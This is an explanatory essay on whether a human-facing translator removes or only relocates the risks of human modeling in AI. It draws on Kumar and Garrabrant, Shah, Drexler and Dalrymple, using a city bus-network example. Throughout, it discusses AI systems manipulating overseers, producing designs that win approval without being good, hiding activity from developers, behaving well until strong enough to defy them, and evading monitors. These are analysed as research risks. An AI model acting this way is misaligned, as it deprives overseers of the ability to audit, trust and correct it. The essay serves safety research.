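# Does a human-facing translator remove the risks of human modeling in AI, or only move them?

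## What does a translator do between people and a solver that knows nothing about them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a language model learns from human writing how people reason, what they approve of and what they tend to overlook. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system could use this knowledge to predict people well enough to win approval for bad work or steer those who rely on it. One response is to split the system into a *solver* and a *translator*. The solver, the most powerful component, searches for answers, such as proofs, plans or designs, to formally stated problems. It is called a *human-blind solver* if its developers train and run it with as little information about people as possible. The translator turns people's requests into formal problems and explains the solver's results to them.

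*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, describes a forerunner of the human-blind solver. This AI may model minds only within an approved level of detail, but it can still become extremely good at material objects and technology. The restriction rules out obvious ways for the AI to work out what its users want, even for a single command, and the entry describes this as a serious drawback. One commenter on the page doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. A translator could recover much of that usefulness by supplying the understanding of people that the solver lacks. The dispute is over whether this arrangement removes the risks of modeling people or only moves them.

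### From a request to an answer and back

A person says what they want in ordinary words. The translator turns this into a *specification*, a formal statement of what a solution must achieve and avoid. The solver searches for a solution that satisfies the specification, a *verifier* checks the solution, and the translator reports the result to the person. The person can then accept the result, refuse it, or change the request and start the process again.

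Small versions of this loop already run. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, study large language models that act as translators for planners, theorem provers and constraint solvers. In their notation a request *x* goes to a language model *G*, which samples a specification *p*. The solver *S* then runs *p* and returns a result *e*:

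*p* ~ *G*(· | *x*),  *e* = *S*(*p*)

The request *x* does not appear in the second expression. The solver receives only *p*, so anything the person wanted that the translator left out of *p* does not affect the search.

A specification also differs from a set of instructions. According to *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), a declarative program states what a solution is and leaves a solver to find one, while an imperative program states how to find one, so its writer has already designed the search. A translator in the strict sense writes only declarative programs. But a language model may begin to solve the problem while it is supposed to be stating it, and the same paper measures what share of a model's reasoning does this. "Translator" and "solver" are names for roles, and the system in either role may be the more capable one. Drexler (2023), in *The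 Open Agency Model*, says of a related design that division of labor does not imply division of competence, and that a large, highly capable model could fill any of the roles.

The verifier checks, by proof or by a bound on probability, that an output meets the specification relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple case to show how much the guarantee depends on that model. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the proof covers 365 days and the world model fails on at most one day in a thousand, the guarantee is about 69%, even if the proof is flawless.

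Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the loop into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. The translator handles the first and last steps, and the solver handles the middle one. The solver can issue a certificate, a record that lets anyone confirm the verdict without trusting the solver. But the certificate applies only to the formula. It does not guarantee that the formula matches the user's question or that the sentence the user reads matches the verdict.

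Some designs let people see how their request is translated for the solver. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments in which a language model turns a plain-English request into a candidate formal statement. The software rejects malformed candidates, and another language model call flags possible mismatches with the request. The user then sees the candidate both as a sentence and in its exact formal syntax. Seeing the syntax helps users who can read it, but others have to rely on the sentence, which a language model also wrote.

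### What the translator has to know

A *human model* is any part of an AI system that predicts or represents what people believe, want, approve of or will do. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both a detailed simulation of one person's reasoning and a crude forecast of how many people will buy umbrellas.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) draw a distinction that matters for everything a translator does. They separate people's actual preferences from the procedures people use to judge whether those preferences are being met. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. The procedures include giving approval, or seeing whether something looks good when time and information are short. They argue that human models represent the procedures rather than the preferences. Their example is a highly accurate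 machine-learning model of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. Such a model could predict every answer correctly and still miss what people want wherever the descriptions mislead them or they judge in haste.

A translator needs a model of people to work out what they mean by a loose phrase when it writes a specification, and to explain the solver's output in concepts they already have. Developers cannot easily train a system to give such explanations while keeping it ignorant of its audience. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the Instrumental Policy by Hiding Information About Humans*, observes that training an AI to answer people's questions already provides enough information to infer how those people see the world.

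### A city asks for a bus network

Suppose a city asks, in one ordinary sentence, for a new bus network that shortens waits without cutting off its outlying districts.

The translator might number the stops, and write *d*ᵢ for the passengers who board at stop *i* in an hour and *f*ᵢ for the buses that call there in an hour. If the buses come at even intervals and passengers turn up at random, the average wait is half the gap between buses, or 1/(2*f*ᵢ) hours. One formal version of the request is then:

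minimize *W* = Σ *d*ᵢ / (2*f*ᵢ), subject to *f*ᵢ ≥ 2 at every existing stop and to the size of the bus fleet

*W* is the total time that an hour's passengers spend waiting, and the condition on *f*ᵢ sets a minimum service of two buses an hour. Suppose a central stop has 1,200 passengers and ten buses an hour, while an outlying stop has ten passengers and two buses. Waiting comes to 3,600 passenger-minutes at the central stop and 150 at the outlying one. Moving one bus an hour from the outlying stop to the central one doubles the outlying total to 300 but reduces the central total to about 3,273, so *W* falls by 177 passenger-minutes. A solver that only minimized *W* would therefore halve the outlying service, but the minimum prevents this.

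The formal version specifies how often buses must call at a stop, but still not where they must go. A shuttle that circles an outlying district twice an hour and never leaves it meets the condition at every stop on its route. Residents would wait fifteen minutes on average for a bus that cannot take them to work or to the hospital. The search may even favor such loops, since a short route uses few vehicles and frees the rest for busy central stops. The verifier would correctly pass the plan, because it meets the specification. The word "strand" implied that residents must be able to get where they need to go, but the translation left that requirement out.

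Vaccarino and colleagues document the same kind of failure on a smaller scale. A solver returns an error message when a specification is malformed, but not when the specification runs with a missing constraint or a mistaken objective. In their experiments across five benchmarks, having a language model review specifications for such errors and rewrite them broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct. Rule-based checks brought the figure down to 1.3%. One of these checks compares the number of objects mentioned in the problem text with the number declared in the specification.

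A check like that could catch a missing bus stop. It would miss the problem with the shuttle, because the city's request doesn't mention routes to the hospital. The benchmarks are also easier to work with than a city council's request, since each comes with correct answers for scoring. Even so, the team found 3,086 problems in one planning benchmark whose wording did not match the official formal version. If benchmark builders can make such mistakes on toy problems, a translator working from a city's vague request has a harder job. To see what is wrong with the shuttle, it needs a human model that includes what people in outlying districts use buses for.

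Some information about people also reaches the solver. The numbers *d*ᵢ are forecasts of where residents will board, so by the wide definition they too come from a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the difficulty with a very similar case, a mass transit system for a new city, which is hard to specify without modeling people at all because people will use it. Still, a solver can be human-blind to a greater or lesser degree, and one given a list of hourly boardings has far less information about people than one given the residents' letters to the council.

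When the translator explains the plan to the council, it might report that average waits fall by a third and that every stop keeps at least two buses an hour. Both statements could be true of the plan with the shuttle. The council would read the same report whether the translator left the shuttle out of it by mistake, because it did not know that the route mattered, or left it out because it predicted that the council would object. The second case is *manipulation*, which means influencing people by misleading them or bypassing their judgment instead of informing it.

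Nobody has a settled method for making an AI explain things to people without manipulating them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists among its open problems how an AI could explain things to its programmers without "putting the programmers inside an argmax", that is, without searching for the output that scores highest on how well the explanation seems to have worked. Such a search favors the report that leaves the council satisfied, whether or not it understood the plan.

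### The dilemma and two views of it

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI that doesn't use human models, but under the heading "Usefulness" they acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that it is not obvious how to put such a system to good use. Someone or something first has to turn a useful task into a well-specified one that is independent of people. They say this would have to be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans".

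Each option has a known weakness. If people do the work alone, the city's planners must write the whole specification by hand, and Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how difficult it is to write a specification without a substantial gap between its contents and its writers' intent. If a system that does not model people does the work, it has little basis for deciding what "strand" means. Kumar and Garrabrant say it is currently hard to see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling humans.

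A translator that models people is neither of the two permitted options, which are people working alone and a system without human models. The translator cannot reliably write the specification that people need without a human model, but including one puts back into the system the kind of knowledge that the designers wanted to keep out, and puts it in the component that talks to people.

The *relocation view* holds that separating the translator from the solver moves the risks of human modeling without lowering them much. The translator has the knowledge of what people want and will approve, and every result reaches them through it. On this view, the solver's ignorance of people does little to protect a council that sees only what the translator shows it.

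The *reduction view* holds that the separation lowers the total risk even though the translator still models people. The system's most powerful search runs with little knowledge of people to exploit, and developers can concentrate their checks on the translator. Drexler claims more broadly that separating roles, together with small steps, more transparency and better means of control, can make imperfect safety techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

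## Why is an AI system's knowledge of people considered dangerous?

Both views assume that human models are dangerous. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives six reasons. The work of a system that models people may be harder to check independently, and the system may pursue a wrongly encoded version of their values or manipulate them. Outsiders may be able to threaten it. It may also mistreat minds that it simulates or produce agent-like subsystems that nobody planned. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model people either very well or not at all, and to decide early which to do. The *February 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, quoted from this advice when announcing their post. A design with a translator is meant to combine the two options, with as little human modeling as possible in the solver and a good human model in the translator.

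### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant begin with audits, which are people's own checks of what a system produces. In their example, developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that an AI for designing a transit system is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on made-up data about a city and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible, and the AI supplies metrics and arguments in their favor. Whether the developers should now trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it models people. An AI that models what people approve of could produce a design that wins approval without being good, whereas one with knowledge only of transit has few ways to make a design look good other than making it good.

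The shuttle that never leaves its outlying district is a bad design that looks good, and a council that saw only a table of bus frequencies might well approve it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a design is good once the council has approved it. Write *g* for the share of candidate designs that are good, *h* for the share of good designs that look good, and *b* for the share of bad designs that look good. Then:

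P(good | looks good) = *gh* / (*gh* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate designs, 100 are good and 900 are bad, and that 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good. The council approves the designs that look good, which are 90 good ones and 90 bad ones. An approved design therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

Now suppose that a system that models approval makes 80% of bad designs look good. The council approves the same 90 good designs along with 720 bad ones, and the chance that an approved design is good falls to 11%. A design picked at random had a 10% chance of being good, so the council has learned almost nothing. A second council with the same habits of judgment would not help much, because the same designs would fool it. A trial run of the buses might help, if the system had not also shaped its designs to pass the trial. If good designs passed nine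 times as often as bad ones, an approved design that passed would have a 53% chance of being good.

Kumar and Garrabrant expect trouble to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to compose than a good design. A search that rewards approval will then tend to find the bad one. People also want not to be fooled, and a system that had learned this preference correctly would avoid fooling them. But the developers would then be trusting the system to have learned it, when the audit was meant to test whether they could trust the system.

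They compare the problem to teaching to the test. If a student studies the material, their test score is a fairly good measure of how much they know. A student who studies only past tests may score just as highly, but the higher the score, the less it reveals about their grasp of the material. In technical terms, a human model raises the *mutual information* between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgment, which is how much one reveals about the other.

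The jump from 10% to 80% in the example happens only if the system both knows about people and chooses its designs partly for how they will look. If it predicted the council's opinion perfectly but never used the prediction, the council's approval would be as informative as before. Researchers have since looked for this kind of selection in language models that learn from human approval.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely either. Developers who see a strange design will probably reject it, change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favors versions of the system that fool them. With the illustrative numbers above, the council approves 18% of the designs from a version without a model of approval and 81% of those from a version with one. If developers thought the two versions equally likely and then saw the council approve a single design, they should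 conclude there was an 82% chance that they had the version with the model. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because it acts only when someone does an audit, while the inner pressure can act throughout the system's own search.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised two doubts about the audit argument in an online exchange in early 2021. He expected the loss of independent audits to matter far less than whether developers had chosen a good way of aligning the system. He also observed that an audit checks whether a system's behavior fits human preferences, so any system that passes must already have some information about those preferences. This second point is correct, but its effect on the audit argument depends on what the information is about. The hourly boardings that the solver receives contain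 some information about where residents want to go and very little about what impresses a council.

### Mistakes that depend on knowing people

The next three dangers involve bugs. Developers could have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system that closely resembles the intended one to be safe, because a mistake could produce any of them. A faulty system still acts on what it knows, but in ways its developers did not intend. If it knows little about people, its errors will depend less on what people want or fear.

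Their toy case of *wrongly encoded values* is a system that pursues an objective without limit and with the sign reversed. If the bus solver maximized total waiting time instead of minimizing it, it would give every stop the minimum of two buses an hour and leave the rest of the fleet in the depot, and passengers would notice on the first morning. If the objective were instead a detailed model of what residents want, the reversed system would search for whatever they would find worst.

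Shah did not find this account convincing, because it assumes that developers build a general-purpose optimizer and then insert a mathematical description of human values that they can never correct. He had seen no other account in which such a mistake would be so bad. Developers who can retrain a system after a bad result are in a much better position, if they notice the result in time.

*Manipulation* extends the audit problem beyond the designs people set out to check to anything else the system might do. Kumar and Garrabrant give examples such as breaking into supposedly secure systems, hiding activity from the developers and manipulating them outright. A good psychological model makes all of this easier, because a system can use it to predict what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modeling as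 "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that predicts people accurately would need only a small change to start using its predictions to steer them.

To explain the plan well, the bus network's translator has to predict which facts about the shuttle the council would want to know. It would need the same prediction to leave those facts out, so the change from informing the council to misleading it can be small. Shah, who disputed most of the list, agreed with the point about manipulation.

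A system that has an accurate account of people's values and works to satisfy them is exposed to *threats*, because another party can gain by threatening to harm what those people value. An extortionist has very little leverage over a solver that knows only about waiting times. This danger arises even when the developers have encoded human values correctly, as long as the system's defenses are poor.

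According to Shah, this worry conflicts with the goal of making AI serve people's interests. Threats can affect a system only if it has that goal, and he still preferred a system that has it. Another participant answered that a system with the right goals could still use a decision procedure that extortionists can exploit, so it would be better to contain the damage from such a mistake. Shah replied that people would want a system to be cautious about huge decisions in unfamiliar situations, so one that gave in to an extortionist without consulting them would already be failing to do what they want.

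### Simulated people and unplanned agents

The other two dangers depend on how closely a human model resembles a human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the improper treatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever properties make people morally relevant. A forecast of boardings at a bus stop clearly lacks those properties, but a simulation that works through a resident's distress to predict a complaint might have them. A system could run such a simulation thousands of times while comparing plans. This is one reason to limit how detailed an AI's models of minds are, as the behaviorist genie does.

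Shah gave mind crime little weight because he expected people to end it fairly quickly if they succeeded in building AI that serves their interests. He was considering total welfare over the whole future, in which a brief period of suffering counts for little. Even if he is right, minds could still suffer before anyone intervenes.

*Unexpected agents* could arise from prediction. One way to predict a strong chess player's next move is to search for a good move, and a predictor that does this has begun to play chess. Similarly, a system that predicts how people pursue their goals may develop parts that pursue goals, and those goals may differ from the developers'. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling raises the chance of this only slightly. Shah agrees that the danger is small and doubts that systems that predict human preferences are always more prone to it.

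Kumar and Garrabrant give the most weight to audits, though they do not fully rank the six dangers. They discuss auditing first and at greatest length, and when they call for more research, they name only auditing and group the rest as "additional points". Their argument about bugs is mainly about the worst outcomes. They expect these to be more likely with human models, whatever the overall chance of a catastrophe, because they depend on information about people. They do not present any of these arguments as decisive.

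### What an overseer can tell apart

By February 2021, Garrabrant thought the post left out his strongest reason for avoiding human models, and he explained that reason in a recorded conversation with Shah that month. The post described modeling and manipulation as close in design space, which suggests that a system might slip from one to the other. Garrabrant still believed that, but he now cared more about whether an overseer who looks inside a system can tell which of the two it is doing.

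An overseer only needs a boundary that excludes all bad behavior and allows enough good behavior for the system to be useful. Garrabrant suggested letting a system think about things like better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers, but not about people at all. This would also exclude plenty of harmless reasoning about people, but the overseer would only have to detect whether the system was thinking about people, without having to judge why.

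In the bus example, an overseer might find that part of the solver's internal activity tracks which council members object to which kinds of route. The solver doesn't need this information, so finding it there would be a warning sign. The same activity would be normal in the translator, which has to know what the council cares about to report to it. The overseer would have to work out whether the translator was using the knowledge to inform the council or to get around it.

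Garrabrant thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish superintelligent thinking about physics from thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that is doing the work honestly. If he is right, developers who split the system might one day be able to check that the solver is not thinking about people, but they could not check whether the translator is trying to manipulate them.

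Even the easier check would need new methods. Garrabrant compared it to preventing a credit-scoring system from using race. Developers can test whether race is recoverable from the last layer of the scoring network and train the network until it is not. He wanted a similar but much better method for thoughts about people. Mutual information would be the natural measure, but he thought it was intractable to compute and suspected that the right replacement was a concept nobody had invented yet.

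An audience member pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general and try to influence whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning was already worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans. He did not know whether a very powerful system could work without reasoning about agents. If it could not, several plans that rely on a system with no knowledge of humans would face a serious problem.

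### Does the task matter more than the feedback?

Shah was open to keeping AI away from tasks that come close to manipulation. His main claim was that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, and that the source of its feedback matters much less. He therefore saw no conflict between avoiding manipulation and using a method such as *iterated amplification*, in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI assistants, and the process repeats. An AI that learned physics this way might still know little about people.

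He supported this with a thought experiment in which a computer program gives a system all its feedback, and then a person takes over and gives exactly the same feedback. Because the signals are the same, the system should learn the same things. Garrabrant agreed that nothing would change for simple tasks, unless the system was waiting for a chance to turn on its developers and could work out that a person was now involved. He thought developers would probably have lost already by the time they had such a system.

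But Garrabrant also pointed out that human feedback often covers more than results. Much of the safety of methods like iterated amplification depends on people checking how a system reached its answer. Nobody knows how to make feedback on reasoning independent of human habits of thought, so a system that receives it also learns about the people who give it. Shah conceded this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated the point. He guessed, using figures he said he had made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but might add only 1% in a sales or marketing system, which has to learn about people anyway.

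The concession matters most for a human-blind solver, since such a solver would do work like physics and engineering. Developers who supervise its reasoning closely would teach it about people. If they judge only its results, the solver has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like an evolutionary search, and people may find that reasoning hard to follow. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds of risk. He leaned toward thinking that the system with human feedback might be more dangerous, but he was not confident and wanted researchers to work on both.

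### What a human-blind system gives up

Shah had made a broader objection in a long comment under the 2019 post. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so twenty bits narrow about a million possible behaviors down to one. A general rule such as "prefer plans with small side effects" supplies only a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems will understand people very well. On this argument, there will always be a limit to how useful a system without human models can be.

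A translator is meant to raise that ceiling by giving the solver a specification that contains many of the necessary bits. The human model that Shah considered unavoidable is then in the translator. His argument does not rule out a useful human-blind solver, but it implies that whatever supplies the solver with good specifications will contain a good model of people.

He also doubted that developers would accept the loss of performance. He thought research on avoiding human models would matter mainly in two situations. In the first, a single group builds very powerful AI well before anyone else and uses it to stop others from building dangerous systems. He considered this particularly unlikely. In the second, countries coordinate strongly enough to stop anyone from building such systems. He called this plausible and had no strong view about its chances, though he guessed that other people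 were pessimistic. Outside these two situations, competitors who let their AI model people would end up with more useful products.

By 2021 he was a little more interested in the approach because of the point about feedback on reasoning, but he still would not have put resources into it. He agreed that some scientific work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with DeepMind's AlphaFold, does not require human models. But he thought an AI could learn general scientific reasoning much more easily from people than alone. He judged close human oversight to be more than a hundred times as likely as this approach to work as a complete plan. Garrabrant gave the human-blind route only a small but real chance of being enough, and thought it was worth investigating because he was dissatisfied with every alternative.

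Much of the disagreement was about oversight. Shah agreed that a system is harder to supervise when its task is close to manipulation, but he expected people to supervise it well enough anyway. For example, they could search its internal concepts for signs of deception or test what it would have done in other circumstances. Garrabrant had much less faith in such methods, so he found a system that never models people more attractive.

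Shah's last objection was that ignorance of people might not protect against a far more capable system. He mostly accepted that it would protect against a system somewhat smarter than humans. Such a system would need to predict its developers' responses in order to behave well until it was strong enough to defy them, and then succeed. But a far more capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn what it needed very quickly. Garrabrant said that he did not want anyone to rely on human-blind systems forever. He agreed that in a sense they only postpone the problem, and Shah did not object to postponing it.

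## Where do open-agency and guaranteed-safe designs put their models of people?

Several published designs divide an AI system into parts that deal with people and parts that search for plans. In an *open agency*, separate components propose, evaluate and carry out plans, and people choose which plan to use. *Guaranteed-safe AI* combines a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Each of these designs has components that do a translator's work, although none of the components is named "translator".

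### Drexler's proposers, critics and explainers

In Drexler's open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, and various generative models propose different plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans, most of which the agency discards. People use the comparisons to choose a plan, and specialized agents carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. Additional models monitor the results and guide revisions.

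For the bus network, one set of models might draft forty networks, another look for faults in them, and a third explain the best five to the council. The drafting models could work mostly from hourly boardings. The critics have to predict what residents would object to, and the explainers have to model what the council understands and cares about. In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler writes that "choice is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation". The components that most need human models therefore come directly before the human decision. He adds that language models can predict human preferences and that these predictions could guide the evaluators.

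Some early readers were unsure how much judging people would do themselves. One commenter under Drexler's first post had assumed that the agency would ask people about every decision. Another replied that an AI model could judge whether plans met the users' preferences, since people could not check such large plans unaided. On that reading, the council still makes the final choice, but only among plans already screened by a model of its preferences. In the earlier example, 180 of 1,000 designs looked good to the council, and half of those were good. If an evaluator predicts the council's taste perfectly and forwards only those 180, the council will approve whichever one it sees. Its approval then gives no further evidence that the design is good, and the chance stays at 50%.

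Drexler does not ask for any component to be human-blind. He would fill most of the roles with language models, and he writes that such models learn to model the human thinking behind the text they predict. A model that drafts bus networks could therefore have the same knowledge of people as the model that explains the networks, and differ from it only in its prompt. However, a footnote in *Role Architectures* allows general models to call on specialist tools for work such as molecular design or theorem proving. These tools need not accept or return ordinary language, so a human-blind solver could be one of them.

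Drexler's design gets its protection mainly from keeping the stakes of each step low. No single proposal, evaluation or explanation should matter very much, and people can revise a plan as results come in. The city could open one outlying route first. Residents on the shuttle would soon tell the council that it does not reach the hospital, and their complaint would not pass through the explainer. This works for mistakes that people notice early and can reverse, but less well for a plan whose harm is slow to appear or hard to trace.

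Drexler also describes a pressure toward pleasing people that small steps do not remove. People keep and copy systems whose results appeal to them, so appealing systems spread even if none of them plans to. He compares this to the domestication of plants, which produced harmful crops like tobacco as well as useful ones like corn. If cities adopt the explainer that leaves councils most satisfied, they create the same outer pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in repeated audits.

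### Elicitors and reviewers in the Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had already proposed a more specific system in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The system was meant to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a worse danger. One part learns how the world works and what people want, another plans, and a third acts. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note calling the draft largely outdated, but the draft describes in unusual detail the jobs that involve people.

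| Component | Job | Need for a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting system | Helps representatives agree on which principles and outcomes to negotiate about | High |
| Modelers | Write a formal world model for people to review | Some, to find what would surprise reviewers |
| Elicitors | Help people express what they want in the formal language | High |
| Policy search | Finds policies that do well on the formal preferences | Only what the formal texts contain |
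| Verified simulator | Searches for ways a policy could go wrong | Only what the formal texts contain |
| Bargaining solver | Selects a policy that balances the stakeholders' interests | A score for each stakeholder |
| Review process | Reports to stakeholders, who decide whether to deploy the policy | High |
| Deployed policy | Carries out the plan and delegates short tasks | Depends on the task |

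The elicitors and the review process are translators. Elicitors turn wishes into formal statements, and the review process turns the search's results into reports that people can act on.

Dalrymple would tune some elicitors to generate outcomes that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that those people would strongly disapprove of. Given the rule of two buses an hour at every stop, such an elicitor should propose the shuttle that never leaves its district. Residents would object, and the council would add a rule about reaching the hospital. To find such outcomes, the elicitor must predict disapproval as accurately as a manipulative translator would need to.

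An elicitor of this kind can expose gaps between the specification and people's judgment, but not mistakes in the judgment itself, so it will tend to miss harmful outcomes that look harmless to people.

The bargaining solver depends on the elicitors even though it never talks to anyone. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, proposes a Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains fairly. In its basic form the rule selects the policy π that maximizes

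(*u*₁(π) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(π) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(π) − *d*ₙ)

where *u*ᵢ(π) is the value of the policy to stakeholder *i*, and *d*ᵢ is what that stakeholder would get on average if a randomly chosen stakeholder decided alone. No stakeholder may end up below *d*ᵢ.

Suppose central and outlying residents each value plans from 0 to 1, and each group's favorite plan is worth nothing to the other. Then each *d*ᵢ is 0.5. A compromise plan is worth 0.8 to central residents and 0.7 to outlying ones, so its product is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The plan with the shuttle is worth 0.9 and 0.4, and the solver rejects it because outlying residents fall below 0.5. But suppose an elicitor recorded only that outlying residents want frequent buses, and the shuttle plan therefore appears to be worth 0.7 to them. Its product becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the solver prefers it to the compromise. The solver's choice is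 then unfair to the actual residents, even though the calculation is fair given the preferences the elicitor recorded.

A commenter on Dalrymple's list raised a different problem with the rule. If a few fanatics want an AI to torment everyone they consider a heretic, one of them might be chosen at random, and that possibility lowers *d*ᵢ for everyone else. Other people might then accept terrible terms to avoid that outcome. The fanatics gain this leverage only because the solver's input includes what people fear, so they would not have it if the solver received only waiting times.

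Dalrymple wanted people to understand the formal texts themselves, and he anticipated the objection that people judge such texts badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He gave three reasons for hope. The best formal concepts might turn out to be surprisingly compact. Large groups can review formal text, and he says at least three people have reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. AI assistants could also help. But he warned that reading a language model's output cannot replace "actually understanding the formal representation", because such models often produce untrue statements.

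If the warning is right, the translator's explanation can help people learn to read the specification, but it can't be their only evidence of what the specification contains. A city could meet this condition by having one of its planners check the bus formula. This would be far harder for the specifications Dalrymple had in mind, which would have to define the absence of a catastrophe in terms that include physics and chemistry. Most of the people affected couldn't read such a specification and would have to trust those who could.

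### Who writes the specification in guaranteed-safe AI?

Guaranteed-safe AI keeps the formal core of Dalrymple's architecture and allows many ways of building each part. The world model may have to cover how people behave, while knowledge of what people want enters mainly through the specification. The verifier needs no knowledge of people, because it only checks an output against the formal world model and specification.

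Dalrymple and colleagues rate ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The levels also differ in who or what supplies the understanding of people.

| Level | Specification | Source of the understanding of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | The judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | The AI |
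| 3 | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | The writers |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states | The writers and the networks |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The AI and the auditors |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | The writers |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | The specification itself |

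Higher safety levels on this scale can require more human modeling. Level 6 needs no AI that understands people, but it takes an enormous amount of skilled work. Level 7 would turn the specification into a full model of what humans want. A solver given that model could hardly be human-blind, and a reversed sign in the objective would have the terrible effect Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

A translator that writes formal specifications belongs at level 5 if people actually audit what it writes. If the council accepts the formula unread, the city is in practice at level 2, with an opaque AI deciding what "strand" means and a formula that makes the process look more rigorous than it is.

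Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI progress to make good specifications easier to write. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticize them, or find cases that satisfy one candidate but not another. Suppose one candidate requires two buses an hour, and another also requires that every resident can reach the hospital within an hour. The shuttle satisfies the first and violates the second, so showing it to the council would make the difference clear without any algebra. Finding such cases is probably the most promising of the three uses for people who can't read formal text. But the translator still selects which cases to show, so people can't object to the ones it leaves out.

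The paper also outlines a way to train a translator without relying on human approval, though only for mathematics. One model translates informal statements into formal ones, and a second tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the second model proves it and the result helps to prove other statements, as the informal original does. This test works because a theorem has known connections to other theorems. A request for buses has no comparable connections that could show that the translator misread it.

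The translator's own conduct is hard to specify formally. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers might instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque model. A report to the city council is advice of this kind, so the verifier could give a guarantee about the bus network without giving one about the report that persuades the council to adopt it.

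The paper suggests that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Engineers can formally forbid a self-driving car from hitting anyone, even if they can't formalize what it means to recognize a pedestrian. This helps less with a translator, because a translator mainly affects what people believe. A rule for the whole system would still have to define what it means to mislead someone.

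### Can a solver that only proves things still persuade people?

Dalrymple's 2023 list of problems includes the risk that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and the comments under the list discuss manipulation in these designs. Dalrymple proposes that people audit specifications instead of judging plans by their apparent consequences. People would still look at simulated consequences, but only to find safety requirements they had forgotten. He argues that because the search for a plan never aims at human approval, it lacks the usual process that produces outputs that fool people. In the earlier example, the share of bad designs that look good would then stay near 10% instead of rising to 80%.

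A commenter described a catastrophe that seemed especially hard to specify, in which AI-driven persuasion leaves all humans "effectively insane". To rule it out, people would need a way to check whether an AI's argument was leading them to a wrong conclusion. The commenter thought this might require fully specifying human values or working out how to do philosophy correctly. Dalrymple's plan did not seem to address or avoid this difficulty.

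Dalrymple answered that his plan avoids the accidental version by limiting the arguments people accept from the solver. The solver may argue only that its proposed plan, combined with the formal world model, satisfies the specification. This argument is descriptive because it concerns what the plan would do. Normative arguments, about what people ought to want, all take place before or during the drafting of the specification. The drafters would have help from AI assistants no smarter than humans, which he suggested could be in the style of *cognitive emulation*, a proposal for AI that reasons in ways people can follow.

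Dalrymple acknowledged that a risk from misuse remains. His plan calls for a world model that is largely agnostic about human behavior, but someone could replace it with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The solver would still give only descriptive arguments for its plan, but the plan would probably produce normative arguments when carried out. He treated this as a problem for governance, to be handled by limiting computing power and monitoring those limits.

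Without such tampering, he expected two provisions to steer the search away from propaganda. One penalizes plans that make the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. The other makes the world model so uncertain about human decisions that it does not assign them definite probabilities. The model could then not reliably predict the result of a plan to control people, so the best way to limit divergence in their lives would be to leave them alone.

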